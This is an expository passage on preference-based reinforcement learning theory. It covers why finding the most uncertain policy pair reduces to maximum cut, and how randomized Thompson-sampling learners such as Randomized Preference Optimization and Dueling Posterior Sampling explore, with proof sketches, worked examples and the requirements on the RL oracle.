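sᵀ(D + A)s = Σ (s_i + s_j)²,

where the sum runs over the edges. An edge contributes 4 if its ends have the same sign and 0 if they have opposite signs. Let the two signs be the two groups, and say that the graph has m edges, of which c run between the groups. Expanding V⁻¹ in powers of 1/λ gives

4sᵀV⁻¹s = 4H/λ − 64(m − c)/λ² + r,

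where r lies between 0 and 256H³/λ³. (The vector 4(D + A)s has H entries of size at most 8H, so its squared length is at most 64H³. Dividing by λ³ and multiplying by 4 gives the bound.)

The first term is the same for every choice of signs. Each additional edge between the groups raises the second term by 64/λ². If λ is greater than 4H³, r is smaller than this increase and cannot change the order, so the pair with the largest bonus gives a maximum cut. A fast method for finding that pair would therefore also solve maximum cut quickly. In the triangle, the ranking is already correct at λ = 4, although this argument requires λ > 108.

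The hardness of this problem comes from the bonus alone, because everything else about it is easy. The process has H states, two actions and no randomness, the learner knows the transition law, and there are fewer than H²/2 past comparisons.

The rules that use labels have the same problem. If the human made each comparison twice and gave opposite answers, then θ̂ = 0, and the same argument holds once λ is doubled. Every policy passes the survival test in Dueling RL, so the learner has to find the most uncertain pair among all policies. If the learner instead uses a single comparator policy π′ that tosses a fair coin at each step, then φ(π′) = 0, and the learner has to maximize √(sᵀV⁻¹s), which leads to the same signs.

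However, the reduction only rules out finding the exact maximum. For H = 10 and λ = 4,000, the squared bonuses of all mirror-image pairs lie within about 2% of each other, so a learner that picked one of these pairs at random would do almost as well as one that found the maximum.

Different features remove the weakness. The chain stays the same, but each edge now has a direction and its own feature. The action at step i, +1 or −1, is added to the features of the edges that start at i and subtracted from the features of those that end there. Over a whole run, the feature of the edge from i to j adds up to s_i − s_j, which is ±2 if the edge runs between the groups and 0 if it doesn't. Before the first label, V is λI, so a mirror-image pair has a squared bonus of exactly 16c/λ. A policy pair with nearly the largest bonus therefore gives nearly the largest cut. Approximating maximum cut beyond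 a certain fixed ratio is also NP-hard, so the learner faces a hard problem even before its first question.

### Would a good approximation do?

The same question arises in linear bandits, where a learner picks an action x from a set and observes ⟨θ\*, x⟩ plus noise. An optimistic learner maximizes ⟨θ, x⟩ over all actions x and all θ in a confidence ellipsoid. In *Tractable Instances of Bilinear Maximization*, Zhang, Hadiji and Combes (2025) studied when this maximum can be computed efficiently. It can be for some action sets, such as those with few corners.

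Zhang and colleagues' hard cases are the ℓp balls with p above 2. The ℓp ball contains the vectors with |x₁|^p + … + |x_d|^p ≤ 1. It is round for p = 2, becomes boxier as p grows, and turns into a cube at p = ∞. For every p above 2, there is some fixed accuracy that no efficient algorithm can guarantee unless P = NP. This is true even when the ellipsoid is centred at zero, which leaves only the bonus to maximize. The problem is then to find the point in the ball that a given matrix maps to the longest vector. They rely on an earlier proof that this maximum length is hard to approximate.

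For p between 2 and ∞ these balls have no flat sides, so the hardness doesn't come only from having many corners. The cube is the set of feature expectations of the chain with features ±e_h. Zhang and colleagues also note that maximum cut reduces to their problem in this case.

They then consider a learner that settles for an approximate solution, with an optimistic value of at least 1 − ε times the maximum. Their example has two actions, the numbers 1 and 1 − ε, and a true θ\* of 1. After some rounds the learner is confident that θ\* is positive. From then on, the optimistic value of the worse action is exactly 1 − ε times that of the better one, so the worse action counts as an approximate solution. If the solver returns it every time, the learner loses ε per round, or about 1,000 over 10,000 rounds when ε = 0.1. For regret of order √T, ε would have to shrink like 1/√T, to about 0.01 for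 10,000 rounds.

Zhang and colleagues' proposition shows that for every ε, some solver with that fixed ratio has linear regret on some problem. This is weaker than the claim in their introduction that a fixed ratio "always yields linear regret", because another solver with the same ratio might return the better action every time.

There is also a reason to expect better results with preferences, where the learner maximizes a gain over a comparator instead of a total value. Let x again be the feature difference between the chosen policy and the comparator, and suppose that the solver always reaches at least 1 − ε times the largest optimistic gain. The true gain of the best policy is then at most the chosen policy's optimistic gain divided by 1 − ε. That optimistic gain exceeds the chosen policy's true gain ⟨θ\*, x⟩ by at most 2β‖x‖_{V⁻¹}. Subtracting the true gain shows that the round's loss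 is at most

(2β‖x‖_{V⁻¹} + ε⟨θ\*, x⟩) / (1 − ε).

The first part is the usual bound, and the second contains the new policy's improvement over the comparator. If the comparator is always the previous policy, these improvements add up to the last policy's value minus the first one's, which doesn't grow with T. The regret is therefore still of order √T, with a bound about 1/(1 − ε) times as large. In the two-action example, a learner whose comparator is the worse action has to switch, because staying has a gain of zero, which is not within 10% of a positive number.

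The rule that picks the most uncertain pair can also use an approximate maximizer. If every chosen pair has a bonus at least 1 − ε times the largest, the bound on the final policy's loss also grows by a factor of 1/(1 − ε).

A fixed approximation ratio, even a poor one like 1/2, would thus be enough for learning from preferences if an efficient algorithm could achieve it. The largest bonus is the greatest distance between two points of a polytope, measured with V⁻¹. For general polytopes described by linear inequalities, this distance is NP-hard to approximate within any constant factor. But occupancy measures form a special kind of polytope, so this result doesn't settle whether an efficient algorithm can achieve a fixed ratio for them.

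### Sets too large to write down

Wu and Sun point out that, besides running the search, algorithms like Dueling RL have to keep track of all the policies that might still be the best, a set that can be exponentially large even with few states and actions. In a chain of 100 steps, the set starts with 2^100 policies.

A learner that knows the transition law doesn't need to write out the whole list. It can check whether a given policy survives by finding the rival that comes closest to eliminating it. This means minimizing a convex function over the polytope, which standard methods do efficiently. But the learner still has to find the most uncertain pair of surviving policies, and these may be scattered over the polytope with gaps between them.

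Reward models cause a similar problem. The version space is the set of models consistent with the labels so far. For a linear reward, the learner can use the confidence ellipsoid, which takes little memory. With 100 features, θ̂ and V together contain 5,150 different numbers. The more general method of Chen, Zhong and colleagues allows any class of preference functions but has no such summary, so the learner has to keep the constraints from all past pairs of trajectories and search for functions that satisfy them. According to Wu and Sun, searching this kind of version space takes time at least exponential in the length of an episode.

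*Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization* (2025) describes an earlier optimistic algorithm for trajectory preferences as computationally infeasible, because the computation it requires grows exponentially with the size of the state space.

### When planning itself is hard

A learner that samples one random reward function and plans for it does not have to maintain a set of policies or maximize a bonus. But planning by dynamic programming still requires the total reward to be a sum of per-step rewards.

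Wu and Sun's version of Thompson sampling for nonlinear rewards works unchanged when the reward depends on the whole trajectory. The learner can still use the labels to determine which reward functions are plausible, and draw one of them. The difficulty is finding the best policy for that function.

Suppose that in the chain, the human gives one point for every edge whose two steps took different actions. The total reward of a run is then the number of edges between the steps that took one action and the steps that took the other. Finding the best policy therefore means finding a maximum cut, which is NP-hard even if the learner knows the reward perfectly. Drawing the reward at random only changes how many points each edge is worth, so the learner still has to solve a weighted maximum cut problem.

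Sometimes the learner can get around this by adding the relevant part of the history to the state. If the reward depends on which of two floors a robot has visited, there are four possible records of its visits, so the number of states grows at most fourfold. With 20 floors, there are about a million possible records. In the chain, the record has to include every earlier action that shares an edge with a later one, which may be nearly all of the earlier actions.

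Theorists still study rewards that depend on the whole trajectory. *Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning from Multi-Source Imperfect Preferences* (2026) allows such rewards and bounds the regret of a learner that gets its labels from several imperfect sources. A regret bound does not limit computing time, so it can hold even for a learner whose planning would take exponentially long.

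## How does randomized exploration choose the pair?

Randomized exploration picks a reward function at random, so the learner only has to find the best policy for that fixed reward, which is ordinary reinforcement learning.

William Thompson proposed randomized exploration in 1933 for medical trials, in which doctors want to treat their patients well while finding out which treatment is best. His rule, Thompson sampling, uses the evidence so far to draw a random guess at how well each treatment works, then gives the next patient the treatment that looks best under that guess. According to *A Broader View of Thompson Sampling* (2025), the method remained obscure throughout the 20th century and has since spread to online advertising and recommendation systems.

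A preference query needs two policies. The methods below differ in what they randomize and in where they get the second policy.

### One round of Randomized Preference Optimization

The algorithm of Schlaginhaufen and colleagues, Randomized Preference Optimization, starts with an arbitrary policy and no labels. It then repeats five steps:

1. Fit the estimate θ̂ to the labels so far.
2. Draw a weight vector θ̃ from a Gaussian distribution with mean θ̂ and covariance β²V⁻¹.
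3. Pass θ̃ to an RL oracle, which returns a nearly optimal policy π for that reward.
4. Run π and the previous round's policy π′ once each, and ask the human which trajectory is better.
5. Add the new feature difference to V.

For the second step, the computer draws d independent standard normal numbers, collects them in a vector z, and computes θ̃ = θ̂ + βV^(−1/2)z. The matrix V^(−1/2) stretches the noise in directions that past comparisons have hardly covered. For the delivery robot with θ̂ = (1, 0), β = 3 and diagonal entries of 100 and 1 in V, the drawn weight on parcels varies around 1 with a standard deviation of 0.3. The weight on collisions varies around 0 with a standard deviation of 3. Here are the values of the robot's five policies for three possible draws:

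| Drawn weights (parcels, collisions) | π′ | A | B | C | D | Best policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1.2, −2.4) | 3.6 | 4.8 | 6.0 | 1.2 | −4.8 | B |
| (0.9, 0.3) | 4.8 | 5.7 | 4.5 | 5.1 | 0.6 | A |
| (1.0, 3.5) | 8.5 | 9.5 | 5.0 | 12.0 | 7.0 | C |

Over many draws, B and C each come out best about 37% of the time and A about 26%. The greedy learner would always run A, and the optimistic learner would never run it. When a draw puts little weight on collisions, the randomized learner runs A and learns almost nothing new from comparing it with π′.

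Suppose the draw leads to B. Its feature difference from π′ is (0, −1), so the entry for collisions in V rises from 1 to 2. If β stays the same, the standard deviation of the next drawn collision weight falls from 3 to about 2.1. The label affects only the estimate. A human with weights (1, −2) prefers B with probability 0.88, and a label favoring B moves the estimated weight on collisions below zero, which makes B more likely in the next round.

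The draws often lie outside the confidence ellipsoid. Their distance from θ̂, measured with V, is β times the length of z, and that length is typically about √d. With the robot's two features, about 61% of draws fall outside. With 100 features, nearly all do, and their distance from θ̂ is around ten times the ellipsoid's radius. The proofs rely on this extra spread, which is also why their guarantees require more data than those for optimism.

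The oracle only has to come within ε = 1/√T of the best value for θ̃, with high probability. Over T rounds these errors add up to about √T, the same order in T as the regret bounds for optimistic learners. In their pole-balancing experiment, Schlaginhaufen and colleagues used proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard method that improves a neural network policy in small steps. PPO does not guarantee this accuracy. They ran 30 PPO steps in each of 30 rounds and compared five pairs of trajectories per round.

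They also replaced the theoretical radius with β = 0.01 + max(1, log t), which rises from about 1 to 3.4 over the 30 rounds. With just two features and a largest reward difference of 3, the theoretical radius would be at least 6.6. The experiment therefore tested a learner that explores less than the one in the theorem.

### Draws around zero

If only the final policy matters, the learner doesn't need to favour policies that look good. The pure-exploration variant of Randomized Preference Optimization therefore draws θ̃ from a distribution centred at zero instead of at θ̂, and keeps the other steps the same. After T rounds, it averages the T estimates θ̂ and calls the oracle once more to find the policy to return.

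The answers now don't affect which policies the learner runs, so it could run the pairs first and ask for all the labels afterwards, as REGIME does. The size of β doesn't matter either if the oracle is exact, because doubling every weight leaves the best policy unchanged.

The averaging gives the earliest estimates, which rest on few labels, the same weight as the latest ones. This fits the proof, which bounds the error of each round's estimate and then averages the bounds. By the argument for REGIME, the last estimate alone would probably satisfy a bound of the same order, since bonuses never increase as V grows.

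In the three-step chain, finding the pair with the largest bonus meant solving a maximum cut problem. Randomized exploration instead draws a vector θ̃ with one random weight per step. With λ = 4, the entries of V⁻¹ (0.1 on the diagonal and −0.025 elsewhere) give the weights of any two steps a correlation of −0.25. The best policy for a draw takes the sign of each coordinate of θ̃, so the learner doesn't need to search. In a chain of 100 steps, the learner would draw 100 numbers, correlate them with a matrix calculation of roughly a million operations, and read off the signs.

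The negative correlation makes policies with mixed signs more likely, and these policies belong to the most uncertain pairs. About 87% of draws give mixed signs, compared with 75% if the signs were independent. The draw therefore reflects how the steps' uncertainties are connected, but once the learner has drawn θ̃, each step has its own reward, so dynamic programming works again.

Suppose the previous policy was (+, +, −) and the new draw gives (+, −, +). The feature difference is (0, −2, 2), and the pair's squared bonus is 1.0, compared with a maximum of 1.4 over all pairs. Adding this comparison to V reduces the pair's squared bonus to 0.5 and lowers the probability that the next draw gives the second and third steps opposite signs from 58% to 47%. The learner therefore shifts toward other comparisons without searching for the most uncertain pair.

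In this small example, the draws are only slightly better than picking policies uniformly at random. With V held fixed, the average squared bonus is 0.65 for two successive policies and 0.60 for two picked uniformly. The advantage is greater when the past comparisons are more lopsided. In a two-step chain with λ = 1 and 100 past comparisons that all had the feature difference (1, 1), about 96% of draws give the two steps opposite signs, compared with 50% of uniform picks.

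In the pole-balancing task, the policies this variant returned performed about as well as one PPO trained on the true reward. The policies it ran during learning did badly, as expected of a learner that ignores the estimate. Schlaginhaufen and colleagues leave open whether one algorithm could achieve both low regret and a good guarantee for the final policy.

### Why compare with the previous policy?

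As with the optimistic rule, the learner already counted the previous policy's loss in the round before. Wu and Sun contrast this with an earlier method by Wang, Liu and Jin that always uses the same comparator. If the robot always used π′ as its comparator, that policy would lose 2 points against B in every round. Half of this counts towards the regret, so 10,000 rounds would add 10,000 to the regret even if the other policy in the pair were always B. A fixed comparator is acceptable when only the final policy matters, as it did for the earlier method.

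The previous policy also helps because the learner chose it before drawing the new noise. Exploration works only if the drawn reward overstates the possible gain over the comparator reasonably often. If the learner took both policies from the same draw, they would be identical, and the predicted gain would always be zero. When the comparator doesn't depend on the draw, the predicted gain can be high or low. Wu and Sun describe this independence as the key to their proof.

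Finally, the two trajectories are more likely to differ than if both came from the same policy, as they did in Christiano and colleagues' 2017 work on learning from human preferences. But in the three-step chain with draws around zero, two successive draws give the same policy about 13% of the time, and the human then sees two identical runs. Draws around θ̂ give the same policy more and more often as the estimate becomes more certain. By then the learner usually runs a good policy, so the repetition wastes labels rather than reducing reward, and a rule for skipping queries can save many of those labels.

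In the version of their algorithm that collects labels in batches, Schlaginhaufen and colleagues use a different comparator, the best policy for the estimate θ̂ at the start of the batch. The learner has not counted this policy's loss before, so the proof needs another argument. Under θ̂, the new policy π can beat the comparator by at most the oracle's error ε. The true gain ⟨θ\*, φ(π) − φ(π′)⟩ can exceed the estimated gain by at most β times the exploration bonus, as long as θ\* lies in the ellipsoid. The comparator's loss is therefore at most

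(loss of π) + β‖φ(π) − φ(π′)‖_{V⁻¹} + ε.

The bonuses still add up to order √T, so the change of comparator raises the regret bound only by a constant factor.

### Noise in the value estimates

Randomized Preference Optimization randomizes only the reward. If the transition law is unknown, the oracle has to explore the environment itself, and the theorem excludes the trajectories the oracle uses. PR-LSVI, the first of two algorithms by Wu and Sun, has no such oracle and adds noise to both the reward and its planning.

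It works in linear Markov decision processes, where the reward and the probability of each next state are linear in the features φ(s, a). The average value of the next state is therefore also linear in φ(s, a), whatever policy the learner follows afterwards, so the learner can estimate it by linear regression.

PR-LSVI starts each round as before, by drawing reward weights from a Gaussian centred on their estimate. It then works backwards from the last step. At each step, it fits a regression to past visits to predict the next state's value from φ(s, a), and adds Gaussian noise to the coefficients. An action's score is its reward under the drawn weights plus this noisy prediction, and the new policy takes the highest-scoring action. The comparator is again the previous policy.

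The noise in the reward depends only on labeled pairs, through the feature differences between their whole trajectories. The noise in the value estimate at each step depends on which state–action features the learner has visited at that step, so it shrinks in every round, with or without a label.

For actions on which the learner has little data, noisy coefficients can predict values far above anything possible, and the backward recursion passes these errors on to earlier steps. At each step, PR-LSVI therefore measures the uncertainty ‖φ(s, a)‖ with the inverse of that step's design matrix. If the uncertainty is above an upper threshold, the algorithm replaces the prediction with H − h, the most that the remaining steps could earn. If it is below half that threshold, the algorithm keeps the prediction, and in between it blends the two smoothly. It doesn't use the more common method of capping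 predictions that are too high, because that would bias the noise in a way that breaks the proof.

This truncation is a form of optimism because it gives an unfamiliar action the best possible future value, which makes the learner more likely to try it. Planning stays easy because the truncation applies to one state–action pair at a time.

However, with the settings in the theorem, the truncation lasts a very long time. The upper threshold is 1/(d^(5/2)·H^(3/2)·√(κ + B²)), where B bounds the length of the reward weights. With d = 2 features, H = 3 steps, B = 2 and κ = 22, it is about 0.0067. An action whose feature vector has length 1 stays above the threshold until the learner has visited that direction more than 22,000 times at that step. Until then, the learner ignores its own estimate of what follows the action. Anyone who wanted to use PR-LSVI would have to choose much larger thresholds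 than the proof allows.

### Draws from a posterior

The Gaussian draws so far take their shape from a confidence ellipsoid, whereas Thompson's original rule is Bayesian. It starts from a prior distribution, which represents the learner's beliefs before seeing any data, and uses Bayes' rule to update it to a posterior distribution as data arrive.

Wu and Sun use this approach in their second algorithm, PbTS, which does not require rewards to be linear. The learner keeps one posterior over reward functions and another over transition laws. It samples a reward function and a transition law, computes the best policy for the sampled problem, and compares it with the previous policy. The learner can therefore visit an unexplored region because the sampled transition law makes it easy to reach, as well as because the sampled reward there is high. The regret bound holds on average over problems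 drawn from the prior, so it is weaker than a bound that holds for every problem.

Computing the posterior is the bottleneck. For nonlinear rewards there is usually no formula for it, and Wu and Sun point to bootstrapping as an approximation. The learner randomly reweights the past data, fits a model to it, and uses that model in place of a posterior draw.

An older algorithm uses new draws for both policies. Novoseller, Wei and colleagues (2019), in *Dueling Posterior Sampling for Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, independently draw two sets of a reward and a transition law, compute the best policy for each set, and run both policies. This requires solving two planning problems per round instead of one. The comparisons should be much like those of a learner that reuses the previous round's policy, because that learner's two policies also come from independent draws, from distributions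 that differ by only one round of data.

Dueling Posterior Sampling uses one feature per state–action pair, which counts how often a trajectory visits that pair. It codes the human's answers as +1/2 and −1/2 and treats them as noisy measurements of the reward difference, so ordinary linear regression gives a Gaussian posterior. It represents the unknown transition probabilities with Dirichlet distributions, the standard Bayesian choice, and updates them by counting transitions.

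The guarantee was the first regret bound for preference-based reinforcement learning, according to Novoseller and colleagues, but it has two weaknesses. It assumes that the probability of preferring a trajectory is 1/2 plus the reward difference, which makes sense only while differences stay below 1/2. It is also asymptotic. With S states and A actions, the regret over T steps eventually grows like S√(2AT log A), but the theorem doesn't bound how long it takes to reach this rate.

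The experiments went beyond these assumptions, since most of the simulated humans answered according to the Bradley–Terry model, with various amounts of noise. One of the three environments was RiverSwim, which has six states and two actions. A small reward is easy to find, but the learner has to persist with the other action to reach a much larger one. The others were Mountain Car, in which a weak car has to rock back and forth to get out of a valley, and random decision processes with ten states. Over 100 runs each, Dueling Posterior Sampling clearly outperformed an earlier preference-based method that explores by taking random actions. It was also competitive with a posterior sampling method that received the true reward at every step.

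In RiverSwim, most versions of the algorithm did better with somewhat noisy answers than with nearly perfect ones. Novoseller and colleagues explain that nearly perfect answers make it harder for the learner to get away from the small reward. Versions that replaced linear regression with Gaussian processes, a more flexible Bayesian model, often performed best even though the regret proof doesn't cover them.

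### Two draws and a record of old preferences

*Best Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Feedback* (Agnihotri, Jain and colleagues, 2025) applies the two-draw scheme to finding a good final policy. Its algorithm, Posterior Sampling for Preference Learning, makes its first draws from distributions determined by a set of already labelled comparisons. At the end, it returns the best policy for the single most probable reward and transition law.

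The algorithm uses two parameters to model the competence of the rater who labelled the old comparisons, so that it relies less on answers from a poor rater. The first is how well the rater knows the true reward weights. The model treats the rater's own weights as a noisy copy of the true ones, with less noise the better the rater knows them. The second is how consistently the rater follows their own weights. This parameter multiplies the reward difference inside the sigmoid, so at zero the rater chooses at random, and at very large values the rater almost always picks the trajectory they score higher.

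This model has no convenient posterior, so in practice Agnihotri and colleagues use bootstrapping. For each draw, they keep each online comparison with probability 0.75 and each old one with probability 0.6, add random noise to the prior, and find the reward and transition law that best fit the remaining data. They do this twice per round to get two policies. The algorithm is inspired by top-two Thompson sampling, but no step forces the two policies to differ.

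In their theorem, the loss of the final policy shrinks like √(S²AH³/K) over K online rounds and exponentially with the number of old comparisons. The exponential rate is hard to take literally, because the formula doesn't measure which states those comparisons cover. With 10,000 states, two actions, ten steps and 200 old comparisons from a nearly perfect rater, the bound is already below 0.0001 after one online round, although the comparisons cover at most 4,000 of the 20,000 state–action pairs.

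In RiverSwim and Mountain Car, the algorithm had lower regret than both Dueling Posterior Sampling and an optimistic learner based on Dueling RL, even when it assumed the wrong competence for the rater. The test against the optimistic learner was uneven, because the new algorithm and Dueling Posterior Sampling could both use 1,000 old comparisons, while the optimistic learner had none. It had been published without a method for including such data. The lower regret relative to Dueling Posterior Sampling is therefore better evidence for the new method, and we learn little from the experiment about whether random draws beat optimism on equal terms.

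Agnihotri and colleagues also tried image generation, using prompts and preferences from the public dataset Pick-a-Pic. Here a trajectory is the 50 steps in which a model turns random noise into a picture. They left out the optimistic learner because its confidence sets would have been too large to search. Posterior Sampling for Preference Learning produced images with higher scores than Dueling Posterior Sampling did, and took 3.7 hours to train instead of 3.5. But the scores came from a weighted mix of two automatic quality models, and the same mix answered the preference queries during training. The learner had 100,000 online rounds for each group of prompts, with one answer per round, far more than a person could supply.

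## Why does a random draw explore enough?

The regret bound for optimistic learners requires the learner's predicted gain over the comparator to be at least as large as the best gain truly available. A random draw often violates this inequality. For Randomized Preference Optimization, Schlaginhaufen and colleagues prove that the inequality holds for a fixed share of draws, and that this is enough to bound the regret.

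### Splitting up the loss of one round

For any weight vector θ, let

f(θ) = max_π ⟨θ, φ(π) − φ(π′)⟩.

This is the best achievable gain over the comparator π′ if θ were the true reward. It is never negative, because π′ is one of the policies. It is also convex in θ, because it is the maximum of the policies' gains, each of which is linear in θ.

Let π be the policy that the oracle returns for the draw θ̃, and let x = φ(π) − φ(π′). The loss from running π is f(θ\*) − ⟨θ\*, x⟩. The oracle guarantees that ⟨θ̃, x⟩ is within ε of f(θ̃), so

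loss ≤ [f(θ\*) − f(θ̃)] + ⟨θ̃ − θ\*, x⟩ + ε.

The bracket is the shortfall, the amount by which the draw understates the best gain. The next term is the error in the predicted gain of the policy that the learner ran. For the three draws from the robot example, with an exact oracle and true weights of (1, −2), the best gain f(θ\*) is 2 and the loss splits up as follows:

| Draw | Policy | f(θ̃) | Shortfall | Prediction error | Loss |
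|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1.2, −2.4) | B | 2.4 | −0.4 | 0.4 | 0 |
| (0.9, 0.3) | A | 0.9 | 1.1 | −0.1 | 1 |
| (1.0, 3.5) | C | 3.5 | −1.5 | 5.5 | 4 |

The third draw leads to a large loss, but the learner finds out something about collisions. The second draw is the real problem, because the randomized learner loses 1 and learns almost nothing. Policy A has a bonus of only 0.1, so an optimistic learner that chose it could lose at most 2 × 3 × 0.1 = 0.6.

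The prediction error is easier to bound than the shortfall. With high probability, θ\* lies within β of θ̂ and every draw in T rounds lies within cβ of θ̂, where c = √(2d log(10dT/δ)). By Cauchy–Schwarz, the error is then at most (1 + c)β‖x‖_{V⁻¹}.

### One draw in six is optimistic enough

We change coordinates by writing θ = θ̂ + βV^(−1/2)z. The confidence ellipsoid then becomes the unit ball, and the draw becomes a vector z of d independent standard normal variables. We write g(z) for the value of f at the corresponding θ.

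Let z̄ be a point in the ball where g is largest. Since g is convex, we can take z̄ to lie on the surface. The slope of g at z̄ has no sideways component, because otherwise moving along the surface would increase g. The tangent plane therefore rises straight outwards, or is flat. A convex function never falls below its tangent planes, so for some s ≥ 0 and every z,

g(z) ≥ g(z̄) + s(⟨z̄, z⟩ − 1).

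If ⟨z̄, z⟩ is at least 1, the draw is at least as optimistic as the most favourable reward in the ellipsoid. This inner product is the component of z in a fixed direction, so it has a standard normal distribution and exceeds 1 with probability 0.159. Schlaginhaufen and colleagues use the lower bound 1/(4√(eπ)), about 0.086, which they call p.

This probability doesn't depend on the number of features, states or policies. The proof only requires z̄ to exist, so the learner never has to solve the optimistic method's hard optimization problem to find it.

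In the robot example, the largest value of f in the ellipsoid is 3, at the weights (1, 3) and (1, −3). About 32% of draws reach it, twice the guaranteed share, because there are two such points. The regret argument only requires a draw to reach the true best gain of 2, and about half do.

The argument comes from Abeille and Lazaric (2016), in *Linear Thompson Sampling Revisited*, who developed it for linear bandits.

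### From one draw in six to a regret bound

The shortfall of the other five draws is at most a multiple of the exploration bonus that an optimistic draw would have had in the same round.

Let θ₁ be such an optimistic draw, π₁ its policy, and x₁ the feature difference between π₁ and the comparator. Let θ₀ be the vector with the smallest f within distance cβ of θ̂. The actual draw is in that region, so f(θ̃) ≥ f(θ₀). The optimistic draw has f(θ₁) ≥ f(θ\*). Therefore

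f(θ\*) − f(θ̃)

≤ f(θ₁) − f(θ₀)

≤ ⟨θ₁ − θ₀, x₁⟩ + ε

≤ 2cβ‖x₁‖_{V⁻¹} + ε.

The second inequality holds because π₁ is one of the policies in the maximum that defines f(θ₀), so f(θ₀) is at least ⟨θ₀, x₁⟩.

The learner didn't make the draw θ₁, but it could have, with probability at least p. Bonuses are never negative, so the average bonus over all draws is at least p times the average over optimistic draws. This gives

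shortfall ≤ (2cβ/p) × (average bonus over all draws) + ε.

In the robot example, all but a negligible fraction of the draws that reach a gain of 2 lead to B or C, where the bonus is 1. The average bonus over all draws is 0.77, because 26% of them lead to A, where the bonus is smaller.

The elliptical potential lemma limits the sum of the bonuses, so it now limits the sum of the shortfalls too. If the optimistic policies still had large bonuses, the learner would run one of them every few rounds, and the new comparisons would shrink those bonuses. Abeille and Lazaric interpret the factor 1/p as the waiting time between optimistic draws, which is about 6 rounds for the true probability and 12 for the paper's bound.

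The draw θ₁ must be optimistic and also lie within cβ of θ̂. Abeille and Lazaric allow for this by replacing p with p/2. Schlaginhaufen and colleagues keep p, and their result still holds because p is far enough below the true probability of 0.159. A draw lies farther than cβ from θ̂ with probability at most δ/(5T), which is less than the difference between p and 0.159 whenever T is at least 3.

### Two changes for preferences

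In a linear bandit, the learner observes the reward of the action itself, so Abeille and Lazaric could use the best total value max_π ⟨θ, φ(π)⟩ instead of a gain over a comparator. Total value doesn't work with preferences. Suppose every run of the robot lasts ten minutes and one feature counts the minutes. That feature cancels in every comparison, so V never grows in its direction, and the uncertainty about a policy's total value never shrinks.

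Subtracting the comparator's value removes such features. It also keeps f convex, because that value is linear in θ. But f and its tangent plane now depend on π′, so the learner must fix the comparator before it draws the noise.

The other change concerns trajectories. As in the optimistic proof, a concentration inequality has to link the expected bonuses to the observed ones. The running total of observed minus expected bonuses is a martingale, meaning that its next step has an average of zero given everything that has happened so far. Freedman's inequality, a standard bound for martingales, then shows that if no bonus exceeds M, with probability at least 1 − δ

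Σ expected bonuses ≤ 2 Σ observed bonuses + 8M log(2/δ).

The proof uses this inequality twice. For the shortfall, the expected bonus averages over both the random draw and the trajectories, because the step with 1/p involves draws that the learner could have made but didn't. For the prediction error, the draw is already fixed, so the expected bonus averages only over the trajectories.

### Where the extra √d comes from

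To pass the tangent plane often enough, the draw needs a spread of about 1 in the direction of z̄. That direction is unknown, so the draw needs the same spread in all d directions. Its length is then about √d, while the ellipsoid has radius 1 in these coordinates.

Shorter draws would rarely work. In 100 dimensions, a random vector of length 1 has a typical component of 0.1 in any given direction, and the chance that this component reaches 0.5 is less than one in a million. Abeille and Lazaric show that the draw doesn't have to be Gaussian, as long as it passes every such plane with a fixed probability and is rarely much longer than √d. A uniform draw from a ball of radius √d, for example, meets both conditions.

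The extra length enters the regret bound through c, because a draw that can lie further away can also have a larger error. Whether posterior sampling can avoid the factor in general is an open problem, according to *Posterior Tempering Explains Variance Inflation in Linear and Generalized Linear Thompson Sampling* (2026). However, *When and why randomised exploration works (in linear bandits)* (Abeille, Janz and Pike-Burke, 2025) shows that it can be avoided for smooth, strongly convex action sets.

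### The two guarantees

The regret bound is now a product of three factors. Ignoring logarithms, the radius β grows like √(κd), the length c of the draws like √d, and the sum of the bonuses like √(dT). The theorem states that with probability at least 1 − δ

R(T) ≤ O(√(κd³T · log³(dT/δ))).

The corresponding bound for optimism lacks the factor c and is of order d√(κT).

For small problems, most of the difference comes from 1/p and the logarithm in c, and less comes from √d. With the robot's two features, T = 10,000 and δ = 0.05, c is about 7.8. The proof then multiplies the sum of the bonuses by about 191β, compared with 2β for optimism. This makes the bound about 96 times as large, although √d = √2 is only about 1.4. The real gap may be much smaller, since the proof uses the worst case at each step.

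The pure-exploration variant draws around zero and returns the best policy for the average of its estimates. With the same probability, its suboptimality is at most

O(√((κd³/T) · log³(dT/δ))).

The proof again uses the tangent plane, this time for an ellipsoid centred at zero. The error of each estimate affects the final choice by at most β times the largest bonus of any pair of policies. By the triangle inequality, that bonus is at most twice the largest bonus of any policy paired with π′. If the oracle is exact, a draw that passes the tangent plane leads to a policy whose bonus when paired with π′ is at least 1/‖z‖ times the largest such bonus.

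So each draw has at least a one-in-six chance of producing a pair whose bonus is at least 1/(2‖z‖) of the largest possible. With 100 features, this fraction is about a twentieth. Drawing at random thus gives a rough approximate solution to the hard problem of finding the most uncertain pair. This doesn't contradict the result that a fixed ratio is NP-hard to achieve for general polytopes, because the guaranteed ratio gets worse as the number of features, d, grows.

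The learner needs about κd³/ε² labels to come within ε of the best policy. REGIME's bound is κ²d²/ε², which is larger whenever κ exceeds d. For two features and a largest reward difference of 3, κd³ is about 180 and κ²d² is about 2,000. This improvement comes from a narrower confidence ellipsoid, which an optimistic learner could also use, so it isn't due to randomization.

### What the oracle has to deliver

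The theorems assume a "probably approximately correct" RL oracle. Given any weight vector θ, accuracy ε and failure probability, the oracle must run in polynomial time and return a policy whose value under θ is within ε of the best, except with that failure probability. Randomized Preference Optimization sets the accuracy of each call in its main loop to 1/√T and the failure probability to δ/(5T). With T = 10,000 and δ = 0.05, each call must return a policy within 0.01 of the best value, with at most a one-in-a-million chance of failure.

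The oracle must do this even for odd rewards, such as one that is high for collisions. If the learner knows the transition probabilities and the problem is small, dynamic programming works. If it doesn't know them, there are algorithms with suitable guarantees for finite decision processes and for linear ones, but they have to run additional episodes.

The regret includes only the runs that the learner compares, not the oracle's episodes. Estimating a value to within ε from random episodes generally takes about 1/ε² episodes, so one call to the oracle may need on the order of T episodes, and all the calls together may need on the order of T². With T = 10,000, that is 100 million episodes, before accounting for the size of the problem, compared with the 20,000 runs included in the regret. Many of the oracle's episodes could be bad by the human's standards, because the oracle optimizes for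 the drawn reward.

This is acceptable if the oracle trains in a simulator, where a crash wastes only computing time. If every episode runs on a real robot, the theorem bounds only a small part of the total loss.

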